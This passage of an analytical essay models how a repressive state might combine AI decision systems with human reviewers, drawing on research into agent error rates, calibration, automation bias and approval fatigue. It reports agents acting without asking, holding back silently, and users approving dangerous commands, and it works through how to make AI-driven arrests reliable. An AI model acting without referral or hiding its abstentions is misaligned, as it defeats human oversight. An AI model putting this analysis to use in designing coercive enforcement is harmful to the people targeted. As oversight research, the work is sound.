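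Rabanser and Papernot find that the common remedy for overconfidence, lowering the AI's stated confidence to match its accuracy, does little to close this gap. If an AI claims 99 percent confidence but is right only 90 percent of the time, its developers can lower the claim, but this usually leaves the cases in the same order. A core that always reads the 18,000 least certain cases would then receive the same files. Better referrals require a score that ranks wrong decisions lower.

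Neither approach accounts for who receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by introducing learning to defer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that the AI refers a case when its expected loss is greater than the reviewer's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. So if the AI has a 70 percent chance of being right about a blurred photograph and the reviewer only 65 percent, the AI should keep the case despite its uncertainty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains the model and the referral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases the expert handles badly.

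Reviewers can therefore help an AI that is more accurate than they are on average. In the million-decision example, 16,200 of the 18,000 reviewed cases (90 percent) end up right, compared with 99 percent for the AI overall. Review still helps because the AI alone would get only half of those 18,000 cases right.

The burden a referral puts on reviewers can also change from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited capacity, for whom the burden of one more referral depends on how busy they already are. An AI might sensibly refer a doubtful permit on a quiet day, but during a wave of protests the same permit would take a reviewer away from decisions the ruler cares about much more.

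### Being right and knowing when it may be wrong

With review, an AI can make more errors if it is better at referring them to humans. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes they see. An AI that errs in 1 percent of its decisions and refers half of its errors leaves a residual error rate of 0.6 percent. An AI that errs twice as often but refers 90 percent of its errors leaves 0.56 percent. The less accurate AI gives the ruler slightly better results but requires more reviewing. If half of each AI's referrals are real errors, the less accurate AI refers 36,000 cases out of a million, compared with 10,000 for the more accurate one.

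*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this with medical audits. An AI read a patient's records, answered a question such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated how confident it was. If its confidence was below a cut-off, the answer went to review. The study covered 16 AI systems and 750 cases, with half of the cases used to choose each system's cut-off and the other half to test it.

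GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To meet a reliability target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 percent of its cases to reviewers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well a system's confidence ranked its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, too few for a useful cut-off, and could meet the target only by sending every case to a human.

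Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without observing any reviewers, that reviewers would get 90 percent of the referred cases right. The percentages of cases needing review depend on that assumption, but the finding about ranking doesn't, because it comes from comparing each system's confidence with its own answers. The ranking finding matters when judging how close a regime is to hybrid enforcement, because those two systems would look equal in a table of accuracy scores.

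Accuracy still matters, because an AI that got half its cases wrong and flagged exactly those would leave the core half a million cases a day to review.

### Grave decisions

Because *e* is an average, it counts all mistakes equally, including those a ruler would fear most. Arresting the wrong general could start a coup, while a wrong parking fine does almost no harm. Grave decisions are also rare, so the core can review all of them.

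Suppose 1,000 of the million daily decisions concern lethal force or the arrest of army officers, and the core reviews every one with a catch rate of 0.95. With *s* = 1, the gain is 1/0.05, or 20. If the ruler tolerates one error in these 1,000 decisions, the AI can make 20, because reviewers will correct 19 of them. A catch rate of 0.95 is between the rates for HSE's typical operator and its best. The typical operator's rate of 0.9 would give a gain of 10.

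Chow's rule gives a similar result. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as having to do a review, the AI should act alone only when it is at least 99.9 percent likely to be right, and few grave cases will be that clear. The rule also requires the AI to estimate this likelihood accurately. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold is not the best choice when the machine's probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Lin and colleagues describe a coarser method, in which the system allows or withholds whole classes of irreversible actions according to their risk. They suggest that broad categories may limit the worst harm even when the AI's confidence in individual cases is unreliable.

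The AI, or a fixed rule, still has to recognize a grave case. An order to shoot is easy to recognize, but an order to arrest a student is harder if the student is a general's daughter and the file doesn't mention it. If one grave mistake in 20 is treated as routine, *s* falls to 0.95 and the gain drops from 20 to about 10.

Reviewing the grave class doesn't correct any mistakes in the other 999,000 decisions, where nearly all of them occur. If the core has no time left to review those decisions, the AI has to meet the ruler's standard on them without help. Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on the work. A ruler may tolerate wrong parking fines, but a tax office that sends thousands of wrong demands every day will eventually face angry protests.

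### Errors that cluster, hide or surface too late

An error rate of 1 percent could mean 10,000 mistakes every day, or none for 99 days and a million on the hundredth, when a flaw affects every copy of the AI at once. The core could handle 10,000 a day but not a million in one day. The flaw might also leave the AI confident in its wrong answers, so that it referred hardly any of them to the core. HSE asks for protective systems that are independent of the systems they guard, and suggests using different technology or manufacturers so that one fault can't disable both. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a file lacks that independence.

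Mistakes can also cluster within a case. One person's case might involve ten decisions, such as an arrest, a charge and an appeal, each with a residual error of 0.28 percent. If mistakes are independent, about 2.8 percent of such cases contain at least one. However, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were linked in runs of real AI agents. When mistakes cluster, fewer people are affected, but each may suffer several.

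The catch rate *h* also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the cases a system refers may be harder than average, and that their difficulty may change with the cut-off. A ruler who tested reviewers on obvious planted mistakes would overestimate both *h* and the gain from review.

Some mistakes can't be recognized from the file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a search for signs of trouble, which a person can act on only if they are accessible, observable and timely. Nothing in the shopkeeper's file showed that his nephew was using the SIM card. If a fifth of the mistakes that reach reviewers can't be recognized from the file, *h* cannot exceed 0.8, however carefully the reviewers read. Omissions limit *s* in the same way. If 30 percent of the AI's mistakes are failures to notice someone it should have noticed, and nobody checks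 the people it left alone, *s* is at most 0.7 and the gain is at most 3.3.

The formula also assumes that every correction undoes all the damage. Lin and colleagues note that passing a case to a human helps most before an irreversible step and may help less as the consequences accumulate. If the core reviews arrests afterwards and each correction undoes only half of the damage, a gain of 3.6 falls to about 1.6, measured in damage instead of mistakes. Reviewers can also run out of time. If they can read only 12,000 of the 18,000 daily referrals, and the AI acts on the rest without waiting, *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the gain from 3.6 to 1.9.

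## How often AI agents err and whether they know when to ask

The examples above assumed that the AI errs in 1 percent of its decisions and refers 90 percent of those errors to a person. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that both numbers are optimistic, the second probably more so. Most of these tests are of agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages.

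### Longer tasks, more errors

AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, so no single error rate describes them. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses more than a hundred software tasks and has timed skilled people on most of them. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the time a person needs. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

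*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's time horizon figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Cutting the error rate from 50 to 20 percent therefore required giving the model tasks less than a fifth as long.

A ruler running a police force would want reliability closer to 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If the curve relating GPT-5's success rate to task length kept its shape, its 99 percent horizon would be about half a minute, but this is a rough extrapolation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so a single smooth curve fits badly for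 the short tasks that matter here.

Newer models do much better, but exactly how much is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, and in May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate of improvement changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

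METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that pace, a horizon of half a minute in August 2025 would grow to half an hour in about two years. Cotra gives a slower average pace for 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, at which the same growth would take more than three years.

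These are all software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, the models did worse on the update's tasks that need more judgement. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Enforcement includes both checkable work, such as matching a phone to its registered owner, and work that takes judgement, such as deciding whether a gathering of shopkeepers was a political meeting.

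### A hundred steps at 99 percent

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing a 100-step task correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To complete 99 percent of such tasks correctly, it would have to get 99.99 percent of its steps right.

Review at each step would help. If the AI refers 90 percent of its errors to a person, who catches 80 percent of those, the error rate per step falls from 1 to 0.28 percent, and the chance of getting through all 100 steps rises from 37 to 76 percent. If half the referrals are real errors, a person has to review about two referrals per task.

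Real agents probably do better than 37 percent at the same error rate per step, because they sometimes notice a bad step and repair it, and because their errors tend to cluster.

It also matters whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer as a person would. It measures this consistency by repeated-run success, the chance that an agent completes a task in every one of several attempts.

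An agent with an 80 percent success rate might always solve the same four tasks in five, or it might have an 80 percent chance on each one. In the second case, it would get any given task right five times in a row only 33 percent of the time. The first kind of agent is easier to supervise because its developers can find out which tasks it fails and send those to people. GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

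Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks. One has 165 general research tasks. The other simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings, and is closer to government office work. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

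The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. Errors are also hard to measure. In the airline benchmark, 24 of the original 50 tasks contained mistakes such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch holds them to the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in an earlier trial, the AI failed every task. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average,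 meaning they met about two-thirds of the grading criteria.

A later round covered six models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index. According to Hong and colleagues, benchmark scores can make models look better than their work because many benchmarks compare new AI with older AI instead of with people, and many include only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model for the test.

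A piece of work can meet most of the criteria and still fall short of the employee standard, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that 65 percent of the work was usable. The result is weak evidence about routine administration, because a ruler's standard for parking fines would be much lower than Epoch's for research. It is better evidence about less routine tasks, such as planning an investigation.

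### Confidence that doesn't track success

An agent can refer its own errors to a human only if it has some idea of when it is wrong. Researchers usually test this by asking the agent how likely it is to succeed and comparing its answers with the results. A calibrated agent, for example, succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks where it gives itself an 80 percent chance.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' predicted and actual success on 100 difficult coding tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent running on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73 percent success and achieved 35 percent. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77 percent and achieved 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 percent and achieved 27 percent.

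The bigger problem for a core is that the models gave similar estimates to successes and failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they inspected finished work. At 0.5, a core would have to read 90 percent of the cases to see 90 percent of the errors.

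Telling the inspecting agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. It cut the share of failed tasks given an estimated chance of success of 0.7 or higher from 72 percent to 45 percent. If a person reviewed everything below 0.7, the share of failed tasks sent to them would therefore rise from 28 percent to 55 percent. Some of that gain came from lower estimates for all work, so reviewers would also receive more good work. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions.

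Other studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short coding tasks. All were overconfident, but successive Claude models were less so. Rabanser and colleagues also found better calibration in recent models, though the models' ability to tell successes from failures improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but can't be read as a probability without correction.

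Training can also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent on tasks in a simulated household, rewarding it for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. Such an agent would warn a human core well about difficult types of case, but less well about slips in ordinary cases.

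### Asking before acting

Some tests measure what the agent does instead of the probabilities it states. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, for example, the agent had to find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick a stop had to be. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about facts that were actually missing or unclear.

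When given all the facts, the four models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to notice gaps in the information themselves, they solved 5 to 39 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks, while GPT-5.3 Codex asked about 14 percent. On the programming tasks, no model reached 40 percent. Between 26 and 57 percent of the models' questions concerned a real gap, so the earlier assumption that half of all referrals are real errors is near the top of that range.

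*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair were almost identical, but in one the agent should act and in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because two records disagreed. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1 percent of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back.

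The models did worst on conflicting evidence, getting both halves right in only 28 percent of pairs. An AI may therefore not notice that the shopkeeper's phone and his movements don't match. The models were also no more careful when their action would change something, such as sending money, than when they were only writing a report, so a ruler could not assume that the AI would be more cautious about an arrest than about a memo. In about 18 percent of the cases where the agent should have held back, it did so without telling anyone, which prevents a wrong action but doesn't alert a reviewer to the case.

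None of these studies measures exactly what share of errors is referred for review, but their results can serve as proxies. The table shows how much review would help if reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors they saw.

| Test | Stand-in for referred share | Review gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary inspection | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Kaddour and colleagues, bug hunt | 0.55 | 1.8 |
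| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks | 0.14 to 0.61 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming tasks | 0.24 to 0.36 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, average model | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 2.7 |

All of these gains are below the 3.6 in the earlier example. They may understate the gain in routine work, because the researchers chose or built tasks that would trip agents up. The models tested are also older than the best ones available in December 2026. Trinh and colleagues found that training a fairly small model to ask better questions improved its results, and that the skill carried over from one type of task to the other.

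DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied decisions closer to administration, including loan approvals and the moderation of online comments. Their eight models were overconfident in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models also differed widely in when they referred cases. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to refer once its accuracy passed about 53 percent, but the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91 percent. When the researchers gave a model the likely accuracy of a prediction and trained it to weigh the consequences, it followed the best referral rule almost perfectly. Without that information, it produced unfounded accuracy figures, and its score fell to about 84 percent. So a developer can fairly easily teach an AI when to refer a case, provided that something else supplies a good estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong.

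### What these tests leave out

No public benchmark tests AI on coercive administration, and even general tests of office work may leave out government. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields that deliberately omits government to focus on the fields where the most advanced models are most valuable. The nearest substitutes are loan approvals, content moderation, customer service and insurance claims, which also involve applying rules to many files, with some hard cases and some people who lie.

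These substitutes could overstate or understate the error rate of an enforcement AI. A ministry that made the same kind of decision a million times could tune its AI to that decision and probably get far fewer errors than a general agent makes on unfamiliar tasks. But a dissident has much stronger reasons to deceive the system than an airline passenger has, and Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from their study. A secret police force also seldom learns whether its decisions were correct. An insurer eventually finds out that a claim was fraudulent, but nobody can check whether a man in prison would have organized a protest. This makes it harder to train the AI and harder for the ruler to know its error rate.

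Most of these tests also measure competence rather than obedience, so a good score on insurance claims would not show whether an AI would refuse to draw up arrest lists.

### Testing the people and the AI together

An evaluator who wants to know how close hybrid enforcement is has to test the AI and its reviewers as one system. A few thousand closed insurance claims would do, if independent experts had agreed on the right outcomes. The AI decides each claim or refers it, and real reviewers handle the referrals under realistic time pressure. The evaluator then reports several figures side by side:

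| Figure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Error rate | Compare the AI's own decisions, including its provisional answers on referred cases, with the experts' |
| Referred share of errors | Divide the errors among the referrals by all the errors |
| Catch rate | Count how many of the errors put before them reviewers correct |
| Wrong reversals | Count how many correct decisions reviewers overturn |
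| Review time | Record the minutes per referral, including time spent looking things up |
| Residual error | Compare the final decisions with the experts' |

The residual error can be calculated from the other figures, but it is also worth measuring directly as a check. If the measured and calculated values differ, someone probably miscounted or measured the other figures under different conditions.

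Reports of a catch rate should also state how much time reviewers had for each file. A common shortcut is to test reviewers separately and give them plenty of time, but a catch rate from reviewers who spent an hour on each file is a poor guide to how reviewers with two minutes will do.

The referred share is the hardest figure to measure when experts can't check every case, because the evaluator has to find errors that the AI didn't flag. In the example with a million decisions, about one in 1,000 of the unreferred decisions was wrong. A random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about ten errors on average, but could easily contain five or 15 by chance. The estimated referred share could then be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95, and the estimated review gain from 3.2 to 4.1.

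*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing begins, repeating runs more often where mistakes are serious, and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Separate reporting matters especially for grave decisions. If one claim in 1,000 is grave, a test of 5,000 claims would include about five, far too few to estimate how often the AI catches them. The evaluator would have to add several hundred more grave claims and report the results for them separately.

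## How well people catch an AI's errors

Most of the examples so far assume that reviewers correct 80 percent of the wrong decisions they see. In experiments, the catch rate *h* has ranged from about 5 percent to almost 90 percent, depending on what people checked and how.

People miss many errors even without an AI to mislead them. Researchers have tested scientific peer review by planting major errors in papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten such errors, and 68 percent of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly.

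Doctors checking their notes do far better. *For the record*, a review of research on voice software in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent, which implies a catch rate of about 0.88. But those errors were common, and a doctor who dictated a note knows what it should say, two advantages that someone checking a police file usually lacks.

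### Following the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

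Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to make them catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which doctors with AI training could consult a language model if they wished. Doctors whose model made no errors scored 84.9 percent, and those whose model gave some wrong advice scored 14 percentage points lower.

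*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that users also defer more to an AI when its answer is hard to verify. Showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more. For *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers asked people questions about videos and replaced a reliable AI assistant with a deceptive one without telling them. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy dropped to about 20 percent, while their confidence barely changed. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of the shopkeeper's file is in much the same position.

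The same pattern appears across a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 members of the public to answer questions on tasks ranging from reading long texts to spotting deception. On the questions where the AI was least confident, the raters also saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could easily be chance.

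Ignoring the AI would not have made them good reviewers either. Without help, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Since the AI was wrong on about 31 percent, people could have corrected only about 29 percent of its errors, even if they had reviewed all of them. These were lay raters answering some very hard questions, and experts might have done much better.

### Rare errors and wandering attention

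People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30 percent when only one search in 100 did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Searchers could tell targets from harmless objects about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they demanded much stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The shift was very large, 1.8 standard deviations, though the true figure may be lower because shifts were bigger in smaller studies. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and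 professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

Part of the problem is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

For a core, the relevant prevalence is the share of errors among the files that reviewers read. If half of the AI's referrals are real errors, as in the million-decision example, this effect should do little harm. It matters much more when the core reads every case of a certain kind. In the earlier example of 1,000 grave decisions, the AI made 20 mistakes, or one in every 50 files, and reviewers caught 19. If reviewers caught only 70 percent, as Wolfe's searchers did at a prevalence of one in 100, six grave mistakes would remain instead of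 one, and the review gain would drop from 20 to 3.3.

The 70 percent is only a rough guide because reviewing files differs from searching suitcases. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was larger among people who learned after every search whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues also cite experiments on sorting tasks in which people without feedback instead began to count borderline cases as targets. Secret police reviewers seldom get such feedback, so they might miss fewer rare mistakes than this research suggests, or overturn correct decisions more often.

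Still, a better AI probably makes its remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, and the catch rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because reviewers see fewer mistakes. The residual error still drops from 2 to 0.4 percent, but review now cuts errors by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. A small improvement in the AI can even raise the residual error. For example, if the error rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent and the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.7, the residual error rises from 0.40 to 0.45 percent.

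A field experiment with 181 professional recruiters had a similar result. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, each recruiter assessed 44 résumés, either alone or with an AI that was about 99, 85 or 75 percent accurate. Recruiters with a poorer AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua attributes this to recruiters choosing how much effort to make, since checking a very good AI is seldom worth it.

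The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarizes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer. If reviewers earn a bonus for each mistake they catch, and mistakes fall from one file in ten to one in 1,000, the bonus has to be 100 times as large to keep the expected reward for reading a file carefully the same. An organization may then rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its people alert. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that even well-motivated supervisors have limited capacity.

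### Approving too quickly

The best recent data on approval come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and the company later reported 97 percent. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The percentages alone don't prove this, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

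*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. While 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, review adds almost no protection at a catch rate of 0.05.

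Other studies describe how human review fails. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effects, so the user couldn't have made an informed choice. A reviewer given an arrest order with only a name and a legal clause would also have too little information to judge it.

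People scrutinize larger questions more closely. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submits, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of those users may have just wanted something else, but the gap suggests that a core might review a standing order more carefully than the arrests made under it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupt the agent more often.

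Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, may be the gravest known case of nominal approval, in which a person formally authorizes each action but hardly examines it. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported 20-second checks that a target was male, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to this account, officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that its information systems are tools for analysts, who must verify each target independently.

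If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch a woman wrongly marked as a target, but hardly any mistake about a man. A man confused with a militant of the same name would have passed the check.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people can't provide the oversight that most of these policies expect. Green thinks nominal oversight is worse than useless, because it makes faulty algorithms look legitimate and lets officials shift responsibility to whoever signed off on the decision. A ruler may find this convenient, since a signature on every arrest order can reassure judges or foreign governments even if the signer catches no errors.

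The table shows how much each of these catch rates would lower the reliability an AI needs, assuming, as before, that it refers 90 percent of its errors. For the radiologists, the catch rate is the share of mammograms they rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Review gain |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors checking speech-recognition notes | 0.88 | 4.8 |
| Baggage searchers, target in 1% of searches | 0.70 | 2.7 |
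| Very experienced radiologists | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| Peer reviewers, nine planted errors | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Claude Code testers, average | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code testers, after 50 requests | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Only the doctors beat the gain of 3.6 in the earlier example. These tasks differ too much to average, and several were meant to expose weaknesses. But a gain of 3 or more seems to require fairly common errors and reviewers with knowledge the AI lacks.

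### When people make the AI's decisions worse

Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions, so a human and an AI together may do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content.

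Combining people with an AI usually beat either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of detecting fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and people alone 55 percent. People who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69 percent of the time, which was much better than people alone but worse than if they had accepted every answer.

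In nearly all of these experiments, a person made the final decision in every case. A core that sees only the cases where the AI has low confidence would overturn far fewer good decisions. Xu and colleagues tested a similar method, sending questions to people when the AI's confidence was low. The best version was right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone, a difference too small for their study to confirm. The method rarely identified the questions on which people would have done better, because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

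The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone, because the two made different mistakes. This required combining diagnoses from both, which is very different from asking a doctor to approve a diagnosis the AI has already made.

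### What the remedies gain and what they cost

Planting test cases is the best-studied remedy. Airport security systems already project fake weapons into images of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in a tenth of 250 displays. Adding 50 test displays with feedback helped them find more of the real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms, but they took about 8 percent longer to decide that a display contained no target.

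Planting targets mostly helped people notice other targets that resembled the planted ones. A core that planted cases of mistaken identity might get better at noticing wrong names but not falsified phone data.

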